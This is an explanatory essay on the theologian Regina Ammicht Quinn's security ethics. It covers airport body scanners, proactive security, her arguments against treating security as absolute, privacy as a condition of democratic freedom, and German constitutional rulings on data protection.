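# Regina Ammicht Quinn on surveillance, privacy and the security society

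## Who Regina Ammicht Quinn is and how she came to write about surveillance

Regina Ammicht Quinn is a German theologian and ethicist at the University of Tübingen. She helped to build security ethics (*Sicherheitsethik*), the study of the values, burdens and side effects involved in making people secure. Her work on surveillance is part of that field and deals mainly with airport body scanners, cameras and the screening of people by their data. She accepts that security is a high value but rejects treating it as an absolute one, because a free society that does so damages itself. She regards privacy as a condition of such a society's other freedoms. She co-wrote or edited much of this work, so a view in a book with her name on the cover is often someone else's.

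### From theodicy to airport security

Regina Ammicht Quinn came to surveillance from questions about evil, the body and human dignity, which she had written about long before she wrote about scanners. According to IxTheo's *Ammicht Quinn, Regina 1957-*, an entry in a theological library index, she comes from Stuttgart and is a Germanist (a scholar of German language and literature), theologian and ethicist. Her early book *Von Lissabon bis Auschwitz* ("From Lisbon to Auschwitz", 1992) deals with theodicy, the question of how a good God can allow evil. Sexual ethics and human dignity are among the most common subject headings for her writing in the index, while "security need" appears twice, though the index collects theology and so undercounts her work on security.

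She works at Tübingen's International Centre for Ethics in the Sciences and Humanities (IZEW, from its German initials). The centre grew out of a 1985 discussion group on ethics in the natural sciences and became a centre spanning several faculties in 1990, according to the University of Tübingen's *History of the Ethics Center*. She and Thomas Potthast became its spokespersons in December 2014. The University of Tübingen's *Jahresrueckblick 2019*, a review of the centre's year, lists her under both the IZEW and the Faculty of Catholic Theology. By 2026 she was a senior professor at the centre, according to Cyber Valley's *2018* (2026). Cyber Valley is an AI research campus in the state of Baden-Württemberg, and she speaks for the independent board that questions its projects on ethical and social grounds. Internet Policy Review's *Regina Ammicht Quinn*, an undated author profile, also lists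 her as director of the university's centre for gender and diversity research.

In 2010 and 2011 she was also *Staatsrätin*, or state councillor, in the government of Baden-Württemberg, responsible for intercultural and interreligious dialogue and "the development of social values". She belonged to no party but, according to IxTheo, had a vote in the government. The portfolio's title suggests that it did not include policing or data protection. The office's only connection to surveillance is that she held it in the same years that she was studying body scanners with federal money.

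The University of Tübingen's *Research Focus Security Ethics* dates the start of that work to 2006, when researchers were becoming more interested in what aviation security would require in future. The group's early topics were body scanners, surveillance and video tracking, and it drew on philosophy, political science, sociology, theology and law.

A body scanner sends millimetre or terahertz waves through a traveller's clothing. Skin, metal and plastics reflect them, so the machine can form an image of the body and of anything hidden on it. According to the University of Tübingen, ethicists worked with five terahertz research groups in a project called THEBEN, which the federal research ministry funded through its civil security programme. The team also planned to work with the technology's likely users and the people they would scan. In July 2010 it held a workshop on how airport scanners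 affect the mobility of disabled people. Ammicht Quinn, Rampp and colleagues (2011) reported on the project in *THEBEN* after it ended.

A successor project, KRETA, took up the subject of the workshop. Ammicht Quinn led it, again with money from the ministry. According to the University of Tübingen's *KRETA*, the team bought its own scanner, ran psychological studies with it, analysed the images, interviewed people and watched what happened at the airport. The project was mainly concerned with travellers whose bodies the software marks as abnormal and therefore as possibly dangerous.

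The group did similar work on video tracking. In 2018 one of its members, Marco Krüger, wrote an ethical assessment for a project that aimed to pick out offenders in crowds using several kinds of sensor.

In *Sicherheitsethik*, the volume she edited in 2014, Ammicht Quinn says that ethicists should take part in research while it is going on, pointing out assumptions, consequences and alternatives. She says their job is not to legitimise technologies that engineers have already developed, and that they have no rulebook that would make the world good if everyone followed it. Her colleague Michael Nagenborg worked out this idea of ethics as a "partner" in design, first in THEBEN and then in later projects.

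An obvious weakness of the arrangement is that a funding programme meant to produce security technology was also paying the people who might have to say that a technology should not exist. Ammicht Quinn and Rampp (2009) had already noticed a related danger in *It’ll turn your heart black you can trust*. They wrote that in uncertain times people call for ethics in the hope of having matters settled before the need arises.

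### Security ethics and its terms

Ammicht Quinn uses "ethics" to mean critical reflection on the morality that people actually live by. Its two questions are what it is right to do in a conflict and what a good life is. For her, the second comes down to what kind of society people want to live in. Security ethics applies both questions to whatever people do in the name of security. This means examining who benefits from a particular way of producing security and whom it restricts or harms.

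The German word *Sicherheit* covers both safety (protection against accidents) and security (protection against malice), which makes the field wider than an English reader might expect. Ammicht Quinn mentions savings, pensions, drinking water, the power supply and the park at night before terrorism. The distinction between safety and security still matters to her, because she thinks people misjudge the two in opposite directions and tend to fear a hijacking too much and road traffic too little.

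*Proactive security* means measures taken against harms that have not happened and may never happen. Ammicht Quinn and Rampp develop the idea from the political scientist Christopher Daase's distinction between danger, threat and risk. A danger involves no hostile actor; their examples are lightning and icy pavements. A threat requires an identifiable actor with the intention and means to cause harm. A risk, in Daase's definition, is the probability of a future harm that present action can influence, and it requires no known enemy. Ammicht Quinn and Rampp think that talk about terrorism had shifted from describing a threat to describing a risk. Officials named no group or plan but implied that an attack could come at any time. The article cites a 2007 news report that Wolfgang Schäuble, then Germany's interior minister, considered a nuclear attack only a matter of time.

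When harm can come from anyone at any moment, waiting looks irresponsible and governments have to act first. But they must then justify their policies by events that may not occur. Ammicht Quinn and Rampp, again following Daase and his co-authors, say that this can lead those in charge to construct threats, exaggerate risks or mix separate dangers together. This claim about incentives does not show that any given warning was false, and a government that has foiled a plot often cannot prove that the plot would have succeeded.

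Proactive security also changes what happens at the checkpoint. Conventionally, a guard or a machine tests what a person has (a pass), what they know (a password) or who they are (a fingerprint). A body scanner also reveals things that have no bearing on security, such as a prosthesis or a nappy. The article treats remote lie detectors as a further step. These expose people to a question or a picture, perhaps without their knowledge, and infer their intentions from their measured physical reactions. The authors argue that the operator is then assessing the person rather than checking whether they may pass.

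The *security paradox* is the observation that the safer a society becomes, the less it tolerates the insecurity that remains. In 2014 and 2016, Ammicht Quinn cites Adalbert Evers and Helga Nowotny, who wrote a 1987 book on dealing with insecurity, for this idea. On this account, insecurity drives a society to develop, and the resulting society keeps asking for more protection as its tolerance for insecurity falls.

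The 2009 article cites figures that point the same way. In a Gallup poll of August 2008, 44 per cent of Americans were very or somewhat afraid that they or their families would fall victim to terrorism, up from 35 per cent in 2002, although the second major attack that people had feared never came. The sociologist Frank Furedi counted 2,037 uses of "at risk" in British newspapers in 1994 and 18,003 in 2000. These figures support the article's more modest point that fear has a history of its own and does not simply follow the facts. They are not strong evidence for a paradox, because the poll compares only two moments in one country and a phrase can become fashionable without anyone being more afraid.

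Ammicht Quinn's own explanation of the paradox draws on theology. She finds the idea that people miss only what they are used to too simple for so complex a phenomenon. The philosopher Leibniz, in his *Theodicy* of 1710, sorted evils into metaphysical ones (mortality and vulnerability), physical ones (suffering and pain) and moral ones (the malice of others), and fitted them all into the best of all possible worlds. The Lisbon earthquake of 1755 shook confidence in this view, and Voltaire wrote a poem against the philosophers who claimed that all was well. Ammicht Quinn argues that when people no longer have a religious story that makes sense of mortality, they redouble their efforts against pain, loss and other people's malice. The loosening of traditional communities adds to the need for security. Demands for security therefore take on the urgency that questions about salvation once had.

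This reading is attractive but hard to test. One would first want to know whether more religious societies ask for less protection than less religious ones of similar wealth.

A *security society* (*Sicherheitsgesellschaft*) is one in which preventing possible harms has become a leading aim of politics and daily life. The term fits what Ammicht Quinn describes, but she did not coin it. The German legal scholars Tobias Singelnstein and Peer Stolle used it as the title of a book, and Ammicht Quinn and Rampp cite the 2008 edition for the point that risk that is present everywhere leaves a society fundamentally unsettled. In the 2014 volume, Ammicht Quinn prefers to speak of security as a "leitmotif" that has taken on the form of a basic value.

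### Who wrote what

The 2009 article appeared in a quarterly of the German Institute for Economic Research and takes its title from a Bruce Springsteen song. It is credited throughout to both Ammicht Quinn and Benjamin Rampp, so its account of proactive security is as much his as hers.

*Sicherheitsethik*, published in 2014, is the fullest statement of the field and the easiest to misattribute, because its chapters have different authors. Ammicht Quinn edited it and wrote the preface and the long introduction. She also wrote a chapter with Nagenborg on what makes security "civil", which deals with the difficulty of separating civilian from military technology, and one with Jessica Heesen on advising politicians. Ammicht Quinn, Nagenborg, Rampp and Andreas Wolkenstein wrote the practical guide at the end, which came out of THEBEN. Heiner Koch wrote the chapter on privacy, as well as those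 on freedom, justice, responsibility and normalisation. Nagenborg alone wrote the chapter on theories of surveillance. Wolkenstein, also writing alone, argues that a body scanner is not acceptable simply because all passengers accept it.

She signed the preface in June 2013, the month the public learned how far foreign intelligence services' surveillance programmes reached. Nagenborg's chapter discusses those revelations, while Ammicht Quinn's introduction is mostly about older and slower changes.

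In 2015 she edited *Intelligente Videoüberwachung*, a handbook on intelligent video surveillance, in which software analyses camera images for faces, objects or behaviour. As editor, she did not necessarily write everything in it. *How Smart Is "Smart Security"?*, a project report from the same year, covers airport screening that combines personal data to sort passengers into risk groups. She is the third of its five authors, after Andreas Baur-Ahrens and Krüger, so she did not necessarily write all of that either.

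The German Congress on Crime Prevention, a large annual meeting of people who work in that field, then made the ethics of prevention its theme for June 2016. The Tübingen group supplied the expert report, which has eight authors and was published the following year in *Prävention und Freiheit* (Ammicht Quinn, Baur-Ahrens and colleagues, 2017). Ammicht Quinn wrote the preliminary note, the opening chapter on what ethics can and may do, and the closing chapter on an ethics of prevention. Heesen wrote on freedom and democracy. Tobias Matzner wrote the case study on video surveillance, which readers could easily mistake for Ammicht Quinn's own view of cameras. Other case studies deal with violence in football, citizens' participation, asylum seekers and information technology.

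### Her latest statements

Her most recent traceable statement on surveillance is an interview about AI and migration, Cyber Valley's *Der Grenzschutz darf nicht über Menschenrechten stehen* ("Border protection must not stand above human rights"). The interview is undated, but she mentions fears that the Taliban now hold Afghan police data, so it dates from August 2021, when they retook Kabul, or later. Her views on later events are unknown. The newest titles in the library index concern care and the business of "digital afterlife", and her recollections published in 2026 are about a 2018 student protest against Cyber Valley.

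The interview returns to the lie detectors of 2009, which by then had a newer form. In the EU project iBorderCTRL, asylum seekers spoke to an on-screen avatar while software looked for signs of deception. Ammicht Quinn objected that the system classified the reactions of traumatised people as lies and recommended sending them back. She first said the detectors were in use at the Greek border, then agreed with the interviewer that they were being tested. She held that no machine should wholly or partly decide about a human life.

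She was just as worried about stored data. Police training projects in Afghanistan had kept participants' names, pictures, fingerprints and scans, and people now feared that the Taliban had all of it. She also did not think that watching a border more closely keeps people from crossing it. She said that people choose riskier paths as more drones, thermal cameras and motion detectors are installed along a route. But she did not want to get rid of the equipment, because rescuers at sea need surveillance technology to see what help people require and how fast. Without it, she said, more people would die in the Mediterranean.

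## Why she holds that security must never be absolute

Ammicht Quinn accepts that people have a moral duty to create and maintain security, because without a basic measure of it nobody can plan ahead, and neither culture nor justice can develop. She wrote this with Rampp in 2009 and repeated it almost word for word in her opening chapter of the 2016 report she produced with colleagues. But she objects to a conclusion people often draw from it, that security is the foundation of all other values rather than one value among several. She argues that nobody can then question a security measure, because whatever value they appeal to supposedly depends on security too.

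The step is also a bad inference, because the premise concerns a basic level of security and gives no reason to prioritize every further increase.

She illustrates the concession with Odysseus, who has his crew tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens and survive. The restriction saves his life, but only because he knows what the danger is and where it lies, the rope holds, and he can rely on the crew to tie him up and to release him afterwards.

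### Fear and vague warnings

The goddess Circe told Odysseus exactly what to expect. Governments that act against terrorism in advance often know much less, so they have fewer reasons to offer. Ammicht Quinn and Rampp think that fear can then take the place of reasons, and they use a famous experiment to explain how.

In 1920 the psychologists John B. Watson and Rosalie Rayner studied a baby, "Little Albert", at a hospital in Baltimore. For some weeks he played with a white rat. When Albert was eleven months old, Watson struck a steel plate with a hammer behind the boy's head just as he reached for the rat. After a few repetitions Albert feared the rat, and also rabbits and fur coats. His mother took him away before Watson could undo the effect.

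Ammicht Quinn and Rampp compare the hammer to repeated, unspecific official warnings of a deadly attack. They argue that the people who issue them hardly need to ask for trust, because they can count on a conditioned reaction. The public leaves the judgement of risk to experts and demands more security measures, which keep the fear alive.

The Little Albert experiment is an analogy here, not evidence about societies. It involved one infant, who could not ask what the noise meant. Adults can compare warnings with events, argue with the minister or stop listening. Conditioned fear also tends to fade when the noise no longer follows, so one could equally infer from the analogy that people will grow bored with warnings of attacks that never happen. The claim about societies needs evidence that warnings without details increase support for security measures, and Ammicht Quinn and Rampp cite no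 study showing this.

In November 2015 the German interior minister, Thomas de Maizière, said he was withholding details of a threat because they would unsettle the public. Matthias Leese, in his chapter for Ammicht Quinn and colleagues, uses the remark as an example of officials arguing from secret knowledge. Citizens learn that they have reason to be afraid but cannot judge how good the reason is. However, a minister may withhold such details to protect an informant.

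The 2009 article is more convincing on the history of fear. From the later nineteenth century, educators attacked parents who frightened children into obedience, and courage became a major aim of upbringing. Today parents again use fear to teach caution about traffic, strangers and food additives. This history makes it plausible that a society can change its attitude to fear, though it does not show that governments caused the change. Ammicht Quinn and Rampp want people to discuss fear calmly and in public. They consider it neither possible nor desirable to banish fear from debates on security. In 2016 Ammicht Quinn advised people to stop and check a decision twice when fear is guiding it.

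### The case for putting security first

One argument for putting security before freedom is that someone killed by terrorists loses every freedom for good, while lost privacy may be restored when the law changes. In Thomas Hobbes's related theory of the state, people give up their freedom to a ruler because the alternative is a war of all against all. Ammicht Quinn reports the popular version of the argument, that once a bomb has destroyed Cologne Cathedral, the Brandenburg Gate or a football stadium, nobody will care about trifles such as data protection. On this view, ethical reflection is a luxury for people who have not yet been in real danger.

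Otto Depenheuer, a professor of public law and legal philosophy in Cologne, made an uncompromising theoretical case for the position in *Selbstbehauptung des Rechtsstaates* ("The Self-Assertion of the Constitutional State", 2007). He holds that all order rests on power and all power ultimately on force. He thinks Germans forgot this in the comfortable 1990s and remembered it only after the attacks of 11 September 2001. In his view, terrorists threaten lives and also deny a people's right to determine its own way of living. He therefore regards them as enemies of the political order, and he expects citizens to make sacrifices for that order in an emergency.

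The practical question at the time was whether the state could shoot down a hijacked passenger plane. In 2006, the Federal Constitutional Court had struck down a law that allowed it. Wolfgang Schäuble, then interior minister, disagreed with the court and recommended Depenheuer's book to readers of the weekly *Die Zeit*.

Schäuble argued more concretely in a 2009 interview with Marek Schadrowski, *Das Grundgesetz ist ein Glücksfall der deutschen Geschichte*. He said that the usual deterrents of criminal law do not work on suicide attackers, since prosecutors must drop a case when the accused is dead. He therefore wanted to punish preparatory acts, such as a stay in a terrorist training camp, and pointed out that German law already had offences of creating a danger.

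Ehrhart Körting, interior minister of the state of Berlin, illustrated the dilemma with a hypothetical warning from Iran that someone was planning a poison attack on the Olympic stadium: "should I do nothing, since I know that torture is practiced in Iran?" He called that "terrorism against reason", according to the World Socialist Web Site (2007), which criticized him for it.

Hans-Peter Friedrich, a later federal interior minister, went further in July 2013, calling security a *Supergrundrecht*, a "super basic right". Leese takes this to mean a right that overrides the others. Ministers had been moving in this direction since before 2001. In 1998, during the debate on bugging private homes, Otto Schily, who was about to become interior minister, called for a fundamentally new view of freedom and security. Leutheusser-Schnarrenberger (2008) recalls this with disapproval in *Auf dem Weg in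 den autoritären Staat*.

Of these statements, only Friedrich's phrase and Depenheuer's theory require security to come before everything else. Someone who thinks security has limits can still punish people for attending training camps and act on a tip about poison.

### Survival and the good life

Ammicht Quinn and Rampp argue that anyone who puts security above all other values is making a moral claim and has to defend it as one. They draw a comparison with Bertolt Brecht's line that food comes first and morality second. They agree with the line, but point out that the duty to feed people is itself a moral duty, one that outranks the protection of property. They also admit that reciting civic virtues in a crisis helps nobody, but they hold that an ethics that offers nothing in a crisis is superfluous at other times too.

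Their central reply is that survival is necessary for a good life but not sufficient. This alone does not settle the matter, because a defender of security can answer that survival should come first, as nothing else is possible without it.

The reply is much stronger when combined with Ammicht Quinn's point that proactive security brings an absolute value, life, into a situation that is merely uncertain. A surveillance measure hardly ever involves a choice between death and a loss of freedom, which is the comparison made in the slogan "everything beats being dead". It gives some people a somewhat smaller chance of being killed, at a definite loss of freedom for many. People accept small risks of death for other goods whenever they drive to see a friend. Even in medicine, she notes, the slogan is difficult to defend for an individual patient.

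Ammicht Quinn also illustrates mere survival with Lion Feuchtwanger's version of the *Odyssey*, in which the sailors whom Circe has turned into pigs refuse to become human again because the sty, though smelly, is safer than the sea. She used "security in the pigsty" as a heading again in a 2017 lecture. The story makes clear what she thinks people lose when they settle for survival, but it will not persuade anyone who would prefer to stay in the sty.

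Depenheuer needs a different answer because he does not believe that "everything beats being dead". He asks citizens to die for the state if necessary, so he would agree that some things matter more than staying alive. Ammicht Quinn and Rampp give him only half a sentence in their discussion of that idea, but they raise a serious objection, which is that he tries to defend the constitutional state by proposing to abolish what it stands for. The real disagreement is over whether a state that suspends its own law has saved anything worth the sacrifice.

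Others who took the need for security seriously also rejected his conclusion. Bielefeldt (2008), in *Gefahrenabwehr im demokratischen Rechtsstaat*, called security a basic task of the democratic state, which holds the monopoly on force but limits its own use of force by law. The philosopher Herlinde Pauer-Studer argued in APuZ (2022), a journal of civic education, that freedom and security are compatible only in a democratic state under the rule of law. She wrote that people facing a crisis should restore and preserve such a state rather than turn to Hobbes's all-powerful ruler.

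From this, Ammicht Quinn and Rampp derive the principle that a society may restrict basic rights but must not give up one of them completely for the sake of another. They consider restrictions normal, since no society fully realises all rights at once, even outside emergencies. But they want each restriction to be justified, and they want part of every right to remain so that people can find their way out of the emergency, which would otherwise become permanent.

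Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, has a similar rule, which forbids any interference with the essence of a basic right. The weakness of both rules is that a government can reduce a right in small steps, none of which abolishes it, and someone has to judge when too little is left.

By 2016 Ammicht Quinn was arguing more simply that security is limited, because nobody can produce or pay for complete security for everyone. She also held that it must have limits, because a free society that increased its security endlessly would hardly be the society it set out to protect. In her chapter of the same report, Jessica Heesen accepts "security first" when life and limb are at stake, since democracy cannot develop among people in constant fear for their lives. But once a democracy exists, she argues, security means above all the security of democratic rights.

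Ammicht Quinn then reads the story of Odysseus a second time. In this reading, the Sirens sing about security itself and promise that people could have it absolutely if they stopped listening to doubts. People need a rope to resist this song too, and safeguards for human dignity and civil liberties serve as that rope.

### Doubts about balancing

Ammicht Quinn distrusts the common idea of settling these conflicts by weighing freedom against security, because the people a measure protects are not always the people who bear its burdens. People also differ in how much risk they will accept, so the same restriction burdens some more than others.

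The freedoms at stake also differ. The men who attacked the magazine *Charlie Hebdo* threatened freedom of opinion, while a security measure adopted in response might restrict freedom of movement. Her Tübingen colleague Nagenborg (2011) reached a related conclusion in *Zum Verhältnis von „Sicherheit“ und „(negativer) Freiheit“*. Using Isaiah Berlin's idea of negative freedom, the freedom from interference by others, he argued that many of these conflicts set one freedom against another.

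Another reason is that the gain in security lies in an uncertain future, while a loss of liberty or an act of discrimination is often felt at once. Ammicht Quinn's best example comes from outside surveillance. In the 1930s the Boston doctor Richard Cabot designed a study to prevent youth crime, with two groups of 325 boys aged about ten. One group received counselling and lasting friendship from professionals, and the other was left alone. Thirty years later Joan McCord looked for crime, alcoholism, serious mental illness and early death in both groups. By the figures Ammicht Quinn cites, 42 per cent of the boys who had received help had such an outcome, against 23 per cent of the others. Many of the men remembered their helpers fondly, and without the comparison group the programme could have seemed successful.

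The idea of the "lesser evil" causes a further problem, because the larger the evil people imagine, the more harm they can justify to prevent it. Her worry about fear matters most here, since a vague warning of a nuclear attack will outweigh almost any loss of privacy.

Most fundamentally, she doubts that freedom and security are opposites. People want security partly in order to live freely, so a measure that takes away their freedom also takes away some of what they wanted to secure. She asks, with the political theorist Mark Neocleous, whether the balance between the two is a "myth" that only ever leads to more security.

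By contrast, *Zum Spannungsverhältnis von Freiheit und Sicherheit*, a set of theses from the German civil liberties organisation Humanistische Union, insists that freedom and security are in tension. It treats the hasty removal of such tensions as a mark of holistic or even totalitarian thinking. One of its examples is the Nazis' German Labour Front, which replaced the trade unions in 1933 and proclaimed peace between workers and employers. The warning is a good one, since a minister could also say that security and freedom belong together to hide a loss of freedom. Ammicht Quinn partly answers it by asking people to bring conflicts into the open, even those they cannot resolve, and to examine the interests and power behind them.

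She nevertheless says that weighing can make sense in individual cases. In 2009 she and Rampp relied on it quite freely, asking what "price" in money, freedom, justice or privacy people would accept for security. The 2016 chapter repeats this question but adds doubts about weighing.

Her rejection of balancing and her willingness to weigh single cases are compatible up to a point. Freedom and security as wholes overlap and have no common unit, but a particular choice can be manageable. If a body scanner can show the guard either a traveller's body or a schematic figure, one can ask what the guard might miss with the figure and what the traveller is spared. Most of her doubts about balancing apply to the scanner too, since the burdens may fall on the wrong people and the gain may be uncertain. But these doubts only give reason to weigh carefully. Her rule of thumb, that a solution should not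 cause bigger problems than there were before, itself requires comparing how big the problems are. She can therefore consistently go on weighing single cases, but her rejection of balancing is less radical than it sounds.

### What she rules out altogether

Ammicht Quinn holds that no gain in security can justify certain acts. In her chapter for Ammicht Quinn and colleagues, she names three: "rescue torture", or torture to save lives; collecting and linking personal data on many people, from very different areas of their lives, without cause or suspicion; and exposing some people's most intimate sphere for the sake of security. She draws on Immanuel Kant's principle that one must never treat a human being merely as a means. She does not count dignity among the values that people can rank, so no gain in security can outweigh it.

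Not everyone in Germany took the ban on torture for granted. In 2002 the deputy police chief of Frankfurt had a kidnapper threatened with pain to find a missing boy. Bielefeldt (2004), in *Das Folterverbot im Rechtsstaat*, noted that readers openly admired the deputy chief in their letters, and feared that terrorism would make torture more and more "thinkable". Kant's principle clearly applies here, because the torturer uses a person's pain as a tool.

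It is less clear what the principle implies for Körting, who proposed only to use what a torturing state might tell him, not to torture anyone himself. The World Socialist Web Site objected that those governments learn from such statements that their methods are welcome. This is an argument from consequences, so anyone who makes it has to weigh the encouragement to torturers against the lives at risk in the stadium.

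The ban on mass data collection also needs more support than Kant's formula provides. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Surveillance Ethics* distinguishes two ways of justifying surveillance without consent. One appeals to the greater good. The other appeals to something about the person that makes them liable to being watched, as when a suspect's telephone is tapped. Collecting data on people who are not under suspicion cannot be justified in the second way. But a defender can reply that the state is not treating these people *merely* as a means, because it is protecting them too. To answer this, Ammicht Quinn needs her further view that being known against one's will itself injures dignity.

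Her wording leaves gaps as well. A state that stored everyone's telephone records but linked them to nothing else might escape the second ban, because that ban refers to data from different areas of life. The third ban looks much wider. Taken literally, it seems to forbid any scanner that shows a guard the body under a traveller's clothes. Yet in 2009 she and Rampp did not call for a ban on scanners, and discussed schematic images as an ethically relevant design choice.

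## Privacy as a condition of freedom, and German data protection

Ammicht Quinn describes privacy as a right not to be known against one's will. People who have this right do not have to consider how every action, remark and meeting might look to a watching public. In 2009 Ammicht Quinn and Rampp placed privacy at the core of human dignity and autonomy. On this view, a state that links people's data without cause wrongs them even if nothing else happens to them.

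She also makes the political claim that in a democracy the right to privacy is the foundation of the freedoms the state guarantees. In her chapter for Ammicht Quinn and colleagues, she says that freedom of speech, assembly and opinion rest on the idea of a private sphere that others may not violate or destroy. Speeches and demonstrations are public, so the claim makes more sense for what comes before them, when people try out opinions on friends, read things they may end up rejecting and decide whom to march with. The secret ballot is the clearest case, since people vote more freely when nobody sees their vote.

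Her claim about privacy resembles the claim about security that she attacks, since both make one value the foundation of others. Her defence is that she allows the state to restrict privacy and rules out only giving it up completely. That is fair, but a minister who calls security the foundation of freedom and accepts limits on security could make the same defence.

An early version of the argument appears in *Ethical Advisory Service for TeraSec* (2007), a report Ammicht Quinn and Pabst wrote for the developers of a terahertz scanner. They distinguished several meanings of privacy: immunity from the judgement of others, control over who has information about us or access to us, and control over decisions about family, relationships and lifestyle. They thought that people could not form relationships without some privacy. Homeless people, who live almost constantly in public, show how much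 everyone needs it. Ammicht Quinn and Pabst also answered the suspicion that anyone who insists on privacy has something to hide. They replied that people mostly do, and that something can be private without being criminal.

The 2007 report called privacy the respect that society pays to the "inviolability" of the individual. From 2009 Ammicht Quinn wrote of "vulnerability" (*Verletzbarkeit*) instead. She may have meant little by the change, but the newer word gives her a better argument, because everyone is equally inviolable but some people are much easier to hurt than others. In her 2016 chapter she says that society owes this respect to everyone equally, so a measure that particularly undermines one group's privacy needs closer scrutiny and perhaps a strong justification. The 2007 report had already given the example of disabled people whose bodies others have handled all their lives.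 Intimacy can seem to them a privilege of "normal" bodies, and a scanner that reveals a prosthesis makes this worse.

### Privacy as a social value

Ammicht Quinn and Rampp write that one person's readiness to give up privacy cannot be generalised, because privacy has a social dimension. They don't explain further, but the 2007 report suggests some reasons. People have different amounts to lose. One traveller does not mind a stranger seeing the outline of their body, while another would rather not fly. In some cultures privacy belongs to the family before the individual, so people who expose themselves also expose their relatives. And if most people give up their privacy willingly, the few who refuse stand out and are suspected of having something to hide, which makes refusing harder.

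People can still give up their own privacy, but they cannot consent on behalf of others.

She does not want privacy to shield abuse at home either. In the 2016 chapter, she says that the safety of vulnerable people must not be a private matter, even in places that count as private. This fits her account well, because if privacy protects people on the grounds that they are vulnerable, a beaten child's claim to help has the same basis as the family's claim to be left alone. If privacy protected the home as such, the police would need a reason to override it whenever they helped the child.

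She goes further and says that privacy must not protect "private" conduct that contradicts a society's guiding ideas of freedom or law. Taken literally, this is too broad. West German law punished sex between men, even between consenting adults, until 1969, and those men needed the protection of privacy. Her claim is defensible if it covers only conduct that takes away someone else's freedom.

It is also unclear how far the state may go to find abuse. Ammicht Quinn and Pabst agree that protecting children matters more than the privacy of those who harm them, but they ask whether the harm is potential, probable or certain. They think a clear and concrete threat may justify choosing safety over privacy, but that a general feeling of insecurity justifies much less.

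The European Union's proposal for "chat control" shows how hard this test is to apply. It would oblige messaging services such as WhatsApp to search messages for illegal images in the name of child protection. In *The government seems to want to demonstrate its ability to act*, a Goethe-Institut interview from the time of the debate, Rainer Rehak, a researcher at the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin, objects that this would breach end-to-end encryption and that the detection is prone to error. Nearly all the people whose messages would be searched are under no concrete suspicion, but the harm to a child in one of the images is certain. The result of the test therefore depends on whether one starts from the people searched or from the child.

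Ammicht Quinn cites several theorists of privacy without discussing them at length. Her own account is probably closest to that of the philosopher Beate Rössler, who values privacy because people need it to lead autonomous lives. Helen Nissenbaum argues that the rules for passing on information depend on the setting in which people share it, so a patient's diagnosis may go to a doctor but not to an employer. Ammicht Quinn and Rampp apply a similar idea to places, warning against moving a security technology from airports to underground stations, football grounds or demonstrations without reassessing it.

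The American legal scholar Daniel Solove doubts that privacy has a single essence and stresses its value to society. Ammicht Quinn cites him when she argues that protecting citizens' privacy is a mark of a secure community. Her list of what people seek in privacy fits Solove's doubt about a single essence, since it includes protection from the powerful, from shame and from intruders.

For her, privacy is a social value in that a free society depends on it and owes it to its members. But the right to privacy belongs to individuals and rests on their dignity. A purely social account would allow the state to sacrifice one person's privacy whenever society kept enough of it overall, which she would not accept.

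### Trust and institutionalised distrust

The 2007 report describes surveillance more as a response to lost trust than as its cause. As people leave traditional communities, they become less sure how others will behave, and confidence in technology tends to replace faith in other people.

She returned to the subject in a 2015 article for the journal *Behemoth*, on the idea that trust and security generate each other. In her 2016 chapter, she accepts that this is partly true, since the police can work more directly and efficiently when people trust them. But she denies that trust is good in itself, and says that it is not the job of ethics to produce it.

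Her first reason is that trust can exclude people. She follows the literary scholar Jan Philipp Reemtsma, who sees families and gangs as the core forms in which trust develops. He notes that both can solve a crisis of trust by throwing someone out. In an unequal society, people who trust each other can easily form alliances against those they consider untrustworthy.

Her second reason concerns power. If people trust an official, the official no longer has to justify decisions to them. An authority that asks for trust may therefore be hiding the opaque or patriarchal way it introduces a security measure. She thinks such an authority would have to know what people are trusting it to do, try to deserve that trust and ultimately return it. She doubts that security agencies can do this.

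Instead, she wants institutionalised distrust, meaning standing checks on power, such as elections, regulation and oversight, that do not depend on the goodwill of those in power. Sociologists such as Piotr Sztompka had described democracy in this way, because voters can regularly remove their rulers. Ammicht Quinn applies the idea to digital surveillance by states and companies, where she thinks protecting privacy and justice requires criteria for distrust more than "trusted" and "trusting" customers. Her emphasis has changed since 2007, when she and Pabst recommended selling terahertz scanners only to "trusted customers", although they also wanted authorities and procedures to confirm that buyers could be trusted.

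Hofmann (2015) made a similar argument in *Constellations of Trust and Distrust in Internet Governance*, after the disclosures of mass surveillance. Hofmann suggests that distrust can lead to new institutions, and gives the example of modern constitutions, whose drafters feared the abuse of power.

Ammicht Quinn admits that distrust is not enough. People who demand regulation must have some trust that they can get it. Overseers also need to understand what they oversee. She points out that digital systems are often too complex for even their users to understand, and that agencies and manufacturers may want to keep the details secret. An oversight board that cannot examine the software therefore has to trust the manufacturer.

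### The census judgment of 1983

German constitutional law recognized a right much like the one she describes long before she wrote about it. In 1983 the federal government planned a census that required every household to answer questions about matters such as housing and work. Many people threatened a boycott. The Federal Constitutional Court suspended the census in April and gave its judgment in December.

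The judges upheld most of the census. They struck down rules that would have let local authorities use the answers to correct their population registers and let officials pass data on to other agencies. More importantly, they derived a right to informational self-determination from human dignity and the free development of the personality. This is the right to decide in principle about the disclosure and use of one's personal data.

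The Court said that people who cannot tell what others know about them may be much less free to plan and decide for themselves. If they think that someone may record any unusual behaviour and keep the record, they will try not to attract attention. If they expect the authorities to register them at a demonstration or in a citizens' initiative, they may stay away. The Court concluded that this harms the common good as well as the individual, because a democracy needs citizens who can act and take part.

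They also held that no data are trivial under automatic processing, since the importance of any piece of data depends on what it can be combined with. But they did not give people ownership of their data. The state may restrict the right for an overriding public interest if a clear and proportionate law specifies the purpose of the data.

The Court's argument about demonstrations is a cautiously worded prediction. The census boycott shows that data collection can also provoke people into protest, but it does not refute the judges, because people who quietly stay at home are much harder to count.

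Ammicht Quinn describes a right not to have to weigh every action in case the public is watching. This is very close to the Court's reasoning, and she shares its view that privacy serves democracy. The judges worried about uncertainty over what the police have stored, which complete openness would remove. She puts slightly more emphasis on people being known against their will. Openness would not solve that problem, although the right the Court created covers it too.

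### Police data analysis and biometric searches

In February 2023 the Court applied the right in a case about software that searches and links separate police databases to show connections between people, places and objects. Hesse and Hamburg had passed laws allowing such analysis, and Hesse was already using a system from the American company Palantir.

Automated analysis can help the police because they hold growing amounts of data in different formats, and officers trying to stop an attack may not have time to search them by hand. The judges accepted this as a legitimate purpose. But they held that the analysis interferes with the right even when the police obtained every record lawfully, because linking records can produce new knowledge about a person. It can also draw in people who gave the police no cause for suspicion, since police files cover witnesses and victims as well as suspects.

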